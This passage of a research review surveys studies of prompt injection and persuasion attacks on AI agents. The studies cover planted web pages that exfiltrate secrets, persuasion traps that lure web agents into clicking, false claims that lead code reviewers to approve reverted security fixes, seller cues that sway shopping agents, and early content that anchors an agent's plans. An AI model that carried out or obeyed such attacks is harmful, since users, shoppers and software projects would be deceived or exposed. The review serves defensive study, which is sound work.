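A benchmark can also test for too few outcomes. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that an attacker may want a response that keeps most of what the user asked for and changes one important fact. Testing many wordings aimed at one outcome does not show that a model resists attacks aimed at other outcomes. Outcomes close to the user's task deserve particular attention because a routine-looking instruction would most naturally produce them.

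Developers' own results need the same care. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, released in 2026, as its most robust model on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. That is evidence of progress over its earlier models, but a ranking alone does not show how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

Wording does not always matter, though. *GitInject* (2026) tested ten paraphrases of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an automated software pipeline. All 20 succeeded in a configuration file that the agent reads, and all 20 failed in the description of a proposed code change. At least for this model and these two attacks, the text's location decided the outcome. Each paraphrase ran only once in each place, but a wording effect as large as the one in GPT-4o would probably have shown up.

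### Wordings that failed

The 96% figure applies when the attacker starts from a page that already works, and finding one by hand can be difficult. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages, each giving a different technical reason for including the secret, and tried each one 10 times on GPT-4o. All 130 trials failed, so the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate is 2.9%. In a further 60 trials with 12 of these pages, the agent never tried to send anything. The new pages apparently failed because they did not prompt the agent to send the secret, not because the model recognised an attack.

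These failures also disproved the researchers' proposed rule that a page would work if the secret was the natural thing to put in the field the page described. Five of the new pages fitted that description but failed like the rest. Without such a rule, an attacker has to find effective pages by trial and error, and a defender cannot list the dangerous ones in advance.

The 130 failures are evidence only about pages that two researchers wrote by hand. *BrowseSafe++* shows that automatically revising an attack based on the agent's responses can work much better, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

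Different wordings also worked on different models. A page that presented the secret as a configuration value worked every time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o-mini. Another, which presented it as part of a login, worked in 85% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and never on GPT-4o. An attacker who does not know which model an agent uses therefore cannot count on a page that worked on another model.

### Resistance in the ChatGPT product

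The strongest counter-evidence comes from ChatGPT, a deployed product. Rahman and Kim put three of their reworded pages on the public web, along with a fourth disguised as an account-recovery notice, and asked ChatGPT to summarise them, using their own account and a made-up secret. ChatGPT did not leak the secret in any of the 48 valid trials, although two of the pages had worked every time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The 95% interval for the true leak rate extends up to 7.4%.

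ChatGPT explicitly declined to reveal the secret on the account-recovery page, and on the others it summarised the page and ignored the planted instruction. The test cannot show what protected the secret, which may have been a different model, stricter instructions or a filter on the pages ChatGPT read. The test was also narrower than the one on GPT-4o, because the researchers looked only for leaks in ChatGPT's replies and did not connect it to tools that could send data elsewhere.

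OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) suggests that both the model and the software around it help resist attacks. OpenAI says most of the attempts it knows of to extract private information from ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. A separate check on outgoing data covers cases where the model is persuaded. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but it is consistent with the 48 failures.

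OpenAI also reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. It gives the example of a 2025 email that looked like an ordinary follow-up about office work but also asked for an employee's details. In tests with one particular user request, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. So although ChatGPT resisted Rahman and Kim's pages, it does not resist every instruction that looks routine.

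### Persuasive styles

An attacker can also state the harmful step openly and surround it with persuasive language. Rashidi compared four styles on GPT-4o-mini in a small test, with 20 trials per style. An appeal to the user's benefit worked in 55% of trials and a claim of authority in 60%, compared with 25% for the plain request and 75% for the role assignment, both described earlier. The agent missed the planted text in only one or two trials per style, so the differences came almost entirely from how it responded after reading the text.

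Among the study's published comparisons, the one between the plain request and the claim of authority came closest to statistical significance (p = 0.054). The study did not compare the two styles with the most different results, but Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.004 for that pair. Correcting for the six possible pairs of styles raises this to about 0.02, which is still significant. However, 20 trials per style are too few to rank the three persuasive styles.

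How closely the harmful action resembles the user's task may matter as much as the style. When Rashidi varied the position of the planted text, the attack never succeeded in five of the 20 scenarios. The harmful actions in those five tended to have little to do with the task, such as secretly copying an outsider into a thank-you email. File tasks, in which the agent was already handling the data that the attacker wanted, were among the most vulnerable. This pattern is only suggestive, because the study did not deliberately vary how closely the action resembled the task. Some of the failed attacks also involved deletions, which may have made the model cautious for other reasons.

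*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested persuasion on a larger scale. The researchers combined each of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, with each of five known ways of manipulating language models. They planted each of the resulting 35 texts in 18 everyday web tasks, for a total of 630 runs per model across six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link leading to a hostile site. The researchers did not test what the agent would do on that site.

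Agents clicked in 948 of the 3,780 runs, or 25%. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in 17% of its runs, but it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so it may have clicked less often because it was a less capable agent.

Each persuasion principle appeared in the same number of runs, so their success rates are easy to compare. Appeals to what other people had done worked most often, in 32% of runs, and appeals to a shared identity least often, in 18%. Among the manipulation methods, open orders to ignore earlier instructions worked least often, in 15% of runs, about half the rate of the best method. This fits the *Decision Hijacking* result. The form of the trap mattered more than the choice of principle or method. In a controlled comparison on one email task, GPT-OSS-120B clicked in 46% of runs with a planted button and 6% with a planted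 link.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed at most a fifth of each planted text so that it mentioned the user's own task, to test whether this made the attack more effective. Across the six models, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 runs on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on a food-delivery task. The effect varied by model: on the delivery task, the success rate rose from 0% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 23% to 20% for DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-5 never clicked with either version.

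This supports the idea that attacks succeed more often when the harmful step looks like part of the task, but the evidence comes from only two tasks. The researchers describe these as the two most vulnerable tasks in the benchmark, yet attacks on them initially succeeded only 3% and 7% of the time, far below the overall average of 25%. The increase might have been smaller on tasks where attacks already worked well.

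In the benchmark, attacks that worked on one model also worked on others more often than Rahman and Kim's pages suggest. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 89% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, compared with an overall success rate of 43% against that model. Part of this overlap may come from tasks that are easy to attack whatever the attack text says. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 was most susceptible to claims of authority, while GPT-5 was most susceptible to appeals to what others had done.

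Pressure alone often achieves little, even in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer writes). In about 10,000 trials on seven models, Mouzouni's *Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (2026) found that most kinds of psychological pressure had no detectable effect on whether agents exploited security flaws, but redescribing the task did.

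## Descriptions and claims that sway an agent's judgement

Attackers wrote most of the planted texts described so far to add a step to the agent's work, such as sending a secret or clicking a link. An attack by content gives the agent false information without changing its task, so that a code-checking agent approves a dangerous change or a shopping agent buys the worse of two kettles.

### Claims in place of commands

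Schlichtkrull (2025) named this kind of attack in *Attacks by Content* and compared it with three that researchers had already studied. The four differ in who delivers the text and whether it contains instructions or claims.

| | Instructions | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| The user types the text | Classic prompt injection | Talking a chatbot out of its rules |
| The agent finds the text | Indirect prompt injection | Attack by content |

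A false claim contains no command for a detector of hidden commands to find, and its wording may not show that it is false. Suppose an agent is looking for a cheap flight. One website contains an instruction to ignore competitors even if they charge less, which a detector could catch. Another promises to refund most of the fare three days after purchase. The agent can't tell from the text whether this offer is generous or fraudulent, because that depends on whether the seller pays the refund.

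Schlichtkrull cites research on deception in which people who judged honesty from the message alone did no better than chance. Language models can also write falsehoods in the style of reliable sources. A filter can't remove everything persuasive, because an agent comparing airlines ought to be persuaded by a lower fare. The agent needs evidence from outside the document about both the claim and its source to tell good claims from bad ones.

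Schlichtkrull wrote 60 fictional scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4, ten in each of six areas. In each, a model acting as a research agent had retrieved a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. The 19 models included the document in 88.6% of cases on average, from 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.3% for three others. The rate was 99.5% for fake charities and lowest for finance (71.4%) and health (75.0%). Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten health documents.

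Larger models were not reliably more careful. Llama 3.1 8B included claims from 78.3% of the documents in its summaries, and the 405B version included claims from 95.0%. But all 60 documents were attacks, so the test cannot distinguish a model that is easily swayed by false claims from one that includes nearly everything it retrieves. Repeating a claim in a summary is also a less serious failure than spending money because of it.

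Some people already write false content for machines. Schlichtkrull cites fake marketplace listings that warn human readers away, so that only automated buyers fall for them.

### Telling a code reviewer that the code is safe

Code review is a good place to study these attacks because researchers can know the right answer in advance. On open-source projects, strangers propose code changes and describe what each one does and why. Many projects now have an agent read the change and its description and recommend whether to accept the change. The description doesn't affect whether the code contains a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit).

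Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, began with a controlled study. They took 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 in which developers had fixed one, and asked six models to judge every file under five wordings of the task. One wording was neutral. The others hinted at a vulnerability, asserted one, hinted that the code was secure, or asserted that it was. That made 14,910 queries. The assertion that the code was secure had by far the largest effect:

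| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral wording | Vulnerable files flagged, "secure" wording | Fixed files flagged, neutral wording | Fixed files flagged, "secure" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
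| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost every vulnerable file to flagging almost none. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell by only 6.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The last two columns show that, with neutral wording, most of the models flagged nearly everything, including files whose vulnerability was gone, so their high detection rates are weak evidence of skill. Of 240 apparent false alarms that the researchers checked by hand, a quarter pointed to other genuine bugs.

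The researchers also checked whether each alarm on a vulnerable file named the actual vulnerability. With neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.4% of its alarms, and with the "secure" wording in 58.5%. Multiplying by the share of files it flagged gives the share in which it really found the problem:

- neutral wording: 97.4% × 42.4% ≈ 41%
- "secure" wording: 75.5% × 58.5% ≈ 44%

The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 52% and 55%. On balance, then, the only alarms that the reassurance suppressed in these two models were about the wrong problem. Such alarms still have some value, since they may lead a person to look at the file. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, named the right vulnerability in only 8 of the 247 files when the wording described them as secure.

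Wording that suggested a vulnerability had little effect on most models, because their detection rates were already close to the maximum. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate was lower, and a hint that the code might contain vulnerabilities reduced it further, from 68.4% to 43.7%.

### Known vulnerabilities in real review tools

In the controlled study, the reassurance was part of the task, which the project writes and an attacker normally cannot change. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only the text that a contributor controls, mainly the description of the change. They chose 33 vulnerabilities that 20 open-source projects had already fixed, and proposed changes that undid the fixes. Two popular tools, Anthropic's Claude Code (17 cases) and CodeRabbit (16), reviewed the changes on isolated copies of the projects.

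This should have been an easy test for the reviewers, because they could search each project's history for the original fix. When the description only named the files, they rejected 29 of the 33 changes. One of the four they accepted restored a vulnerability that matters only in a setup the project's developers advise against. The other three were accepted because of a bug in CodeRabbit. When the researchers simulated a repair of that bug, CodeRabbit rejected all three in repeated reviews.

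Stock claims did not help the attacker. The researchers tried combinations of three types: appeals to the author's authority, assertions that the code was correct, and a misleading statement of purpose. In 264 tests, these turned only one rejection into an approval, and that code change was rejected in all five repeat reviews. The claims sometimes hurt the attacker's chances. Claude Code had accepted only one change with a bare description, and it rejected that change when a misleading statement of purpose was added, because the code plainly did the opposite of what was stated. It also treated claims of expertise as a warning sign, writing in one review that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

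Arguments written for the particular change worked much better. A language model wrote a detailed technical argument for each one, and the tools approved 15 of the 33 changes at the first attempt. Attackers who could first test their arguments on a private copy of the reviewer eventually got 32 approved, all 17 with Claude Code and 15 of 16 with CodeRabbit. The tools had approved four of those 32 without any attack, so the attacks reversed 28 of the 29 original rejections. One accepted description contained a bogus mathematical proof that the change was safe, and the reviewer rated the change's security 10 out of 10.

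Alexopoulos and colleagues call all this a framing effect, but many of the descriptions made false statements about what the code did, so they are closer to attacks by content.

### The advantage of rehearsal

Many open-source projects publish their reviewer's configuration, so the attacker can easily set up a private copy and test submissions on it until one works, for less than $2 per attempt. The project's own reviewer receives only the polished submission, with no record of the failed attempts.

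Most of the advantage of rehearsal came from what the attacker learned from earlier rejections, not from having more tries. The researchers checked this on the 17 cases that had failed at first and succeeded after rehearsal. For each, they generated ten new descriptions without using anything learned from those rejections. At least one was approved in 7 of the 17 cases, but none of the approved descriptions passed all five repeat reviews. Resubmitting the changes with their bare descriptions did worse still, with 18 approvals in 290 reviews. A limit on repeated submissions to the real project would therefore not remove the advantage of rehearsal.

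A change that passes review in an attacker's rehearsal may be rejected in the real attack. When the researchers submitted the approved changes for review again, Claude Code approved them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. An attacker with a single chance would fail in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, although a failed proposal does the attacker little harm.

The one change that never got through restored a vulnerability involving a command well known to be dangerous. CodeRabbit flagged the command every time, whatever the description said. This suggests that descriptions have the most influence when the danger is less clear from the code itself.

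The 32 successes have some limits. In the Claude Code half of the test, the same model wrote and reviewed the descriptions, which may have helped the attacker. An approval is only a recommendation, and a human maintainer may still refuse the change. The researchers did not test people but expect that people would find these descriptions suspicious. Hiding the descriptions from the reviewer removes the attacker's advantage but has a drawback, which is discussed with the other filtering defences.

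### Author reputation, task wording and earlier verdicts

A second study, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), kept each piece of code fixed and varied one cue at a time. The cues were who had written the code, how the task was worded, and what an earlier check had concluded. Each had a reassuring and an alarming version. For example, the author was a senior security engineer or a new junior developer, and the earlier check had found the code safe or vulnerable. The researchers tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their fixed counterparts, and on more than 2,200 vulnerable functions in Java and Python.

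Susceptibility here is the difference in detection rate between the alarming and reassuring versions of a cue, divided by the detection rate with a neutral prompt. If a model finds 80% of vulnerabilities with a neutral prompt, 84% with the alarming cue and 64% with the reassuring one, its susceptibility is (84 − 64) ÷ 80 = 25%. Average susceptibility was 33.2% for task wording, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for author reputation. These are relative changes in detection, so the 33.2% doesn't mean that a third of all verdicts changed.

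Task wording shifted detection in the same direction in every model. In one pair of wordings, stressing the benefit of clearing safe code quickly lowered detection in C and C++ by an average of 25 points compared with neutral wording, while stressing the consequences of missing a vulnerability barely changed it. Security reviewers presumably have those consequences in mind already, whereas the benefit of a quick approval gives a model a new reason to approve. The other pair asked the model either to verify that code met a standard or to look for violations. The researchers acknowledge that these are somewhat different tasks, so that result is less clearly a framing effect.

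The other two cues sometimes backfired:

- With a high-status security author, GPT-5.2 found slightly more vulnerabilities than with a junior one. The difference was 4.4 points in C and C++.
- When an earlier check had explicitly labelled the code vulnerable, GPT-5.2 became less likely to flag it, by 9 points.
- Mistral Small 3 also moved away from an explicit verdict, by 9.4 points overall. When the prompt said only that the code had passed or failed a check, it moved 21.6 points in the expected direction.
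- Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more vulnerabilities under the high-status author in all three languages, though the difference in C and C++ was too small to be significant.

Claude's average change in C and C++ was small, but individual results changed in both directions. With the security-engineer cue, Claude missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was senior and 15 only when the author was junior. An attacker who used this cue on Claude would gain about as many approvals as they lost, and could not predict whether it would help in a given case.

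Cues had more effect on the detection of vulnerabilities that take reasoning to find. Author reputation changed detection by an average of 17 points for problems such as using memory after the program has released it, and by 9 points for problems with a recognisable pattern. Earlier verdicts had a similarly uneven effect. This is consistent with CodeRabbit still flagging the dangerous command. Stressing the benefit of quick approval was the exception, as it reduced detection of both kinds about equally.

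### A change in willingness, not in skill

Shahriar and colleagues found that when an alarming cue made a model detect more vulnerabilities, it also raised false alarms by almost the same amount. Across 48 combinations of model, cue and version, each extra point of detection came with 0.994 extra points of false alarms (95% interval 0.916 to 1.073). The cues change how readily a model labels code vulnerable, but do little to help it tell vulnerable code from fixed code.

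The models' explanations support the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerabilities only when the prompt named a senior security engineer as the author. It correctly identified the problem in two of them, gave a partly correct explanation for two more, and gave a wrong explanation for the other five.

The rise in false alarms on fixed code is good evidence that agents do not use a cue such as a junior author sensibly. The cue could be legitimate information, since inexperienced developers may well make more mistakes. But Shahriar and colleagues argue that a reviewer who used it sensibly would read the code more closely, which should not turn up more problems in fixed code.

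However, the tested models were already close to chance at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, so the cue had little ability to damage. Half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, so a model that flagged functions at random would be right in half of its alarms, and the tested models were right in 49–55%. The near-perfect match between detection and false alarms may not hold for models that are good at the task. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, reassurance lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarms by 41 points but its detection by only 22.

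Shahriar and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could use these cues. In a simulated review tool, they attached forged information about the author, the purpose of the task and earlier checks to code that each model had correctly flagged. With all three cues together, Llama 3.3 reversed 97% of its correct alarms, and the other four open models reversed 75–93%. The commercial models reversed fewer, with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for GPT-5.2 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude reversed more alarms when given only the cue about the task's purpose (33%) than when given all three.

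These attackers succeeded without rehearsing their text or adapting it to the model, which seems to contradict the failure of stock claims against Claude Code and CodeRabbit. But the reviewers here had much less information. They saw a single function, without the project or its history, so they could not check the claims. The forged text also put its reassurance in routine-looking details rather than open boasts about the author. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the cues, because the comparison was with code that had no accompanying information, and any added text might have changed some verdicts.

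### Product recommendations

Sellers write the descriptions that shopping agents read, and have a reason to slant them. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama, lists of ten invented products and asked for suggestions, repeating each setup 100 times. In each test, one product's description contained a familiar sales technique.

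Claiming that a coffee machine was popular raised its recommendation rate by 10–20 percentage points in five of the six models and moved it up the list in all six. Two common tactics for marketing to people had the opposite effect. Saying that stock was running out lowered the rate by 14–22 points in five models, and presenting the product as exclusive lowered it by 24–30 points in all six. Appeals to authority had no consistent effect.

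These averages include only the products whose rate changed significantly, so they overstate what a typical seller would gain. The 20-point figure for popularity, from the largest Llama model, is an average of only three of the ten products. The effects were also weaker on real Amazon listings, which are longer and already full of sales talk. Even so, a popularity claim raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rates for three laptops from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13%, and from 12% to 32%.

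The clearest sign of bad judgement was how the models responded to discounts. Advertising a discount without changing the price raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recommendation rate by 37 points, averaged over the five coffee machines with a significant change. Halving the price raised it by 1 point, averaged over three machines. Advertising a discount and halving the price had the same effect on the largest Llama model.

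### Agents in a web shop

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents use an online shop instead of choosing from a list. The agent had two product pages open and put one of the products in the cart. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, adding to one of the pages a sentence about popularity, expert approval, scarcity, a drawback or a special offer.

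These sentences affected the average model's choices most when the two products had the same price and rating, which left the agent with nothing else to compare. They shifted choices by 53 percentage points in GPT-5, 56 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 62 in GPT-4o. When prices and ratings differed, as they usually do in real shops, the shifts fell to 13, 37 and 31 points.

The strongest cue was an endorsement attributed to a well-known product-review site, followed by a two-for-one offer and a best-seller claim. Accepting a two-for-one offer is a mistake only if the offer is false, and the agents had no way to check whether it was.

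Thirty people faced the same choices among products with differing prices and ratings, and the added sentences shifted their choices by 9.9 points. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more susceptible than people. The evidence for this is mixed for the added sentences, because nine of the 17 models shifted by less than the human average. It is stronger for customer ratings. A higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 5 points among people and by more than 20 points in 15 of the models. This makes fake ratings a promising method for attackers, although the experiment did not test them.

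An agent may resist a cue only because it has another bias. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored the added sentences because it nearly always chose whichever product it had seen first. Clear preferences from the user were more useful. When a profile said that the user did not trust experts, expert endorsements lost almost all their influence.

### What a cue is worth in money

If an agent nearly always chooses the product with the cue when prices are equal, whichever of two cues is used, the success rates cannot show which cue is stronger. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore raised the price of the product with the cue until the agent chose it over a closely matched rival only half the time. The cue's price equivalent is the smallest percentage premium at which the agent picks that product in at most half of trials. If the agent picks it in 60% of trials at an 8% premium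 and in 40% at 12%, linear interpolation gives a price equivalent of 10%.

The researchers ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products and placing each product first equally often. In GPT-4o, a claim that more than 10,000 customers had chosen the product was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. At equal prices, GPT-4o also chose the product with a bland factual sentence almost every time and the one with a scarcity claim 95% of the time, but these cues were worth only 2% and 1.6% of the price. Cues can therefore cause large shifts between equally priced products, like those in the web shop, even if a small price difference would outweigh them.

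The table gives the price equivalents for headphones. It also includes Jev, the decision system from *Decision Hijacking*, which the researchers audited separately. It leaves out Amazon's Nova Micro, which often chose the more expensive product even without a cue.

| Model | Very strong popularity claim | Relevant expert approval | Scarcity | Favourable wording of the return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
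| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% or less | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jev | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

Only strong popularity claims worked on every model. Vague praise, such as calling a product popular, was worth 2% or less. Scarcity claims made Claude Sonnet less likely to choose a product, and it chose the scarce one in only 19% of trials at equal prices. Expert approval had to come from the relevant field. For GPT-4o, a coffee machine recommendation was worth 1.9% when it came from audio experts and 21.6% when it came from experts in the relevant field. Jev never chose the machine with the irrelevant recommendation in 144 trials at equal prices.

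A popularity claim is real evidence if it is true, so an agent that pays more because of it may be reasoning well. The last column is a purer test of judgement because both listings described the same return rate, one as the share of buyers who keep the product and the other as the share who return it. This strict framing effect led GPT-4o to accept a 22.3% higher price but made no difference to Llama 3.3 70B.

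Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between cues, because the price equivalent also depends on how strongly price affects each model's choices. When one of two otherwise identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o mini chose the more expensive one in 35% of trials and GPT-4o in 1%. The experiment also used only six product pairs in each category, and the agent had to choose between two products without being able to search further or read reviews.

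### Sellers and platforms together

A seller's wording matters more if the agent sees that seller's product first, and the platform controls the order of products. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which a platform and six sellers learned by trial and error what earned them the most. The shopping agent was a formula rather than a language model, and it combined quality and price with biases measured in earlier studies.

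The outcome measure was the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When the platform and sellers both learned, this measure fell by 37.1% compared with a market in which the platform ranked products by quality and nobody manipulated descriptions. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because better products had higher profit margins, so their sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions, which led the agent to choose better products. Persuasion did serious harm only when the platform ranked products purely by what sellers paid.

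That result assumes that good sellers can spend the most on persuasion. A fraudster who delivers nothing has almost no costs and could outspend them, but the simulation included no such seller. The result is therefore better evidence about competition between ordinary businesses than about deliberate attacks. In an attack, the agent would still have to judge whether a claim is true, even if the ranking were honest.

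## Early content that fixes the direction of an agent's plan

If an attacker slants the first plan an agent makes on a long job, the slant may remain even after later results come in, because the first plan stays in the agent's input. Revising the plan as it works should give the agent several chances to detect a false claim, compared with one for a shopping agent that chooses between two product pages.

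### How earlier plans stay in the input

Suppose a bank asks an agent whether to approve a loan, and the applicant's documents exaggerate how secure their income is. The agent's first plan leans toward approval. It then looks up the bank's lending policy and finds that the applicant has too much debt for direct approval. A good agent would then revise its plan.

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, describe this process in rounds. In each round, the agent has a plan *p*, takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*. Some designs add a check *f*, such as a critique of the plan. If *q* is the user's task, the agent's input after two rounds is:

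(q, p₁, a₁, o₁, f₁, p₂, a₂, o₂, f₂)

The model writes its third plan from all of this, including both the slanted first plan and the lending policy, so the agent changes direction only if the model gives the policy more weight than the first plan.

A model's earlier mistakes can cause new ones if they stay in its input, even without an attacker. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long series of simple additions and replaced their earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, possibly because they did not refer back to their earlier answers.

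Reasoning gives less protection when the model has to examine the earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong solutions to problems and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On ten competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution cut gpt-oss-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. On most of the benchmarks, labelling the solution as wrong did not restore accuracy.

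### Correction round by round

Zang and colleagues measured how well feedback corrects a slant that an attacker has introduced. They built 112 tasks in 16 domains, including finance, healthcare and online shopping. In each task, the attacker controlled one document from an outside party, and the agent's tools could return enough trustworthy evidence to refute it. GPT-5.1 carried out the tasks with four feedback designs:

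- ReAct revises the plan from tool results alone.
- Self-Refine adds the model's own critique of its plan.
- Reflexion adds a written reflection on the run so far.
- CRITIC adds information from independent sources.

The researchers used three existing attacks, ranging from open commands to changes designed to escape notice. For each round, they counted how many of the plans still slanted at the start were corrected by the end. In a separate test, they forced the plan to stay slanted through one chosen round and measured how much this raised the attack's final success rate.

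| Round | Slanted plans corrected | Rise in final attack success when the slant is forced through this round |
|---|---|---|
| First | 46.0% | 29.9 points |
| Second | 12.8% | 9.0 points |
| Third | 7.1% | 3.8 points |

The correction rates account for the attacks' 43.5% success rate. Of every 100 slanted plans, about 54 survive the first round, 47 the second and 44 the third (0.54 × 0.87 × 0.93 ≈ 0.44).

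### Harder cases or weaker feedback

The rates could fall even if later feedback is just as strong, because the first round may correct the easy cases and leave the hard ones. Suppose that 48 of 100 slanted plans are easy to correct and 52 are hard, and that every round corrects 90% of the remaining easy plans and 5% of the remaining hard ones. The first round would then correct 46% of the plans, the second 13% of those still slanted, and the third 6%. These rates almost exactly match the published ones.

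Forcing the slant through one round helps distinguish between the two explanations. If every round were equally good at correcting a given case, forcing the slant through any one of them would have the same effect, because each case would lose one chance of correction. In the example above, final success would rise by about 3 points whichever round the researchers chose, but the actual increases differed greatly between rounds.

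The figures also give a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. The first round normally corrects 46 of every 100 slanted plans. Forcing the slant to persist through that round left about 30 more plans per 100 slanted at the end, so later rounds corrected only about 16 of the 46, or 35%. Among plans whose slant survived the first round without being forced, later rounds corrected 19%. The plans that the first round normally corrects are therefore somewhat easier to fix, but later rounds still missed most of them.

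This test removed a chance of correction, but it also added the slanted conclusion to the revised plan, where the model read it again in later rounds. Later feedback may have failed partly because of this extra text.

In the reverse test, the researchers replaced the slanted plan with a corrected one. Doing this in the first round cut the attack's final success rate by 13.7 percentage points, and doing it later helped less. Even with the first-round correction, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time, presumably because the attacker's document remained in the input and could slant the plan again.

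A third test changed when the attacker's content arrived. The attack succeeded 43.5% of the time when the agent had the content before planning, and 38.7%, 34.4% and 29.9% of the time when it arrived after the first, second and third rounds. The agent always had the same number of feedback rounds after the content arrived, so the amount of feedback does not explain why early content succeeded more often. Zang and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the start of planning. But success fell by 4 to 5 points per round, with no sharp drop once the first plan was in place.

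### What keeps a slant in place

Zang and colleagues tested the role of history by keeping the attacker's content the same and changing what the model could see of earlier rounds. Attack success fell from 43.5% to 30.7% when the model could see only the task and the previous round. It fell to 27.2% when they kept the whole history but replaced the passages that supported the attacker's conclusion with neutral text. The neutral version had the same structure as the original, so the history's content mattered more than its length.

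The first plan had a strong influence of its own. The researchers wrote four versions of it for each task, keeping the attacker's document and the first observation unchanged:

| First plan | Attack success | Slants corrected in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the opposite conclusion | 6.0% | 89.5% |
| Neutral | 17.3% | 69.0% |
| Mildly favours the attacker | 45.1% | 44.2% |
| Strongly favours the attacker | 37.4% | 52.0% |

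A strongly biased plan was easier to correct than a mildly biased one, probably because it openly ignored the criteria for the task.

Missing evidence mattered even more than history. The attacks succeeded in 58.8% of cases when tool results contained nothing against the attacker's conclusion, in the usual 43.5% when the agent searched for itself, and in 18.3% when the researchers supplied all the relevant evidence. The tools held enough evidence in every task, so when the agent searched for itself, many of its failures came from not finding that evidence.

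These results come from one model on tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, though the ordering of rounds was the same for all four feedback designs. The researchers also built a new attack that exploits this weakness. Averaged over six agent designs and five models, it succeeded in 76.1% of cases when the attacker could first query the agent and 72.0% when they could not.

### Harmless requests that open the way

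One of the attacks in the diagnostic tests came from an earlier study, Nakash, Kour and colleagues' *Breaking ReAct Agents* (2025). The attacker plants text that contains a harmless request, such as a simple sum, as well as a malicious instruction. The researchers call this a foot-in-the-door attack, after the psychological finding that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

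They tested four models, all since superseded, on 510 attacks that each aimed at one harmful action. The harmless request called for one of eight tools, such as a calculator or a timer. The agent had that tool in some runs but not others.

| Model | Malicious instruction alone | With a harmless request, tool available | With a harmless request, tool missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 30.3% | 66.2% | 37.0% |
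| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 91.6% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.5% | 93.8% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 54.1% | 29.0% |
| Mean | 41.9% | 76.4% | 47.0% |

Most of the increase in attack success depended on the agent having the requested tool. Across all eight tools, requesting one the agent lacked slightly lowered success in both Llama models. Nakash and colleagues stress that the attack still works without the tool, but the mean success rate they cite, 56.9% for a missing calculator, was the best result among the eight.

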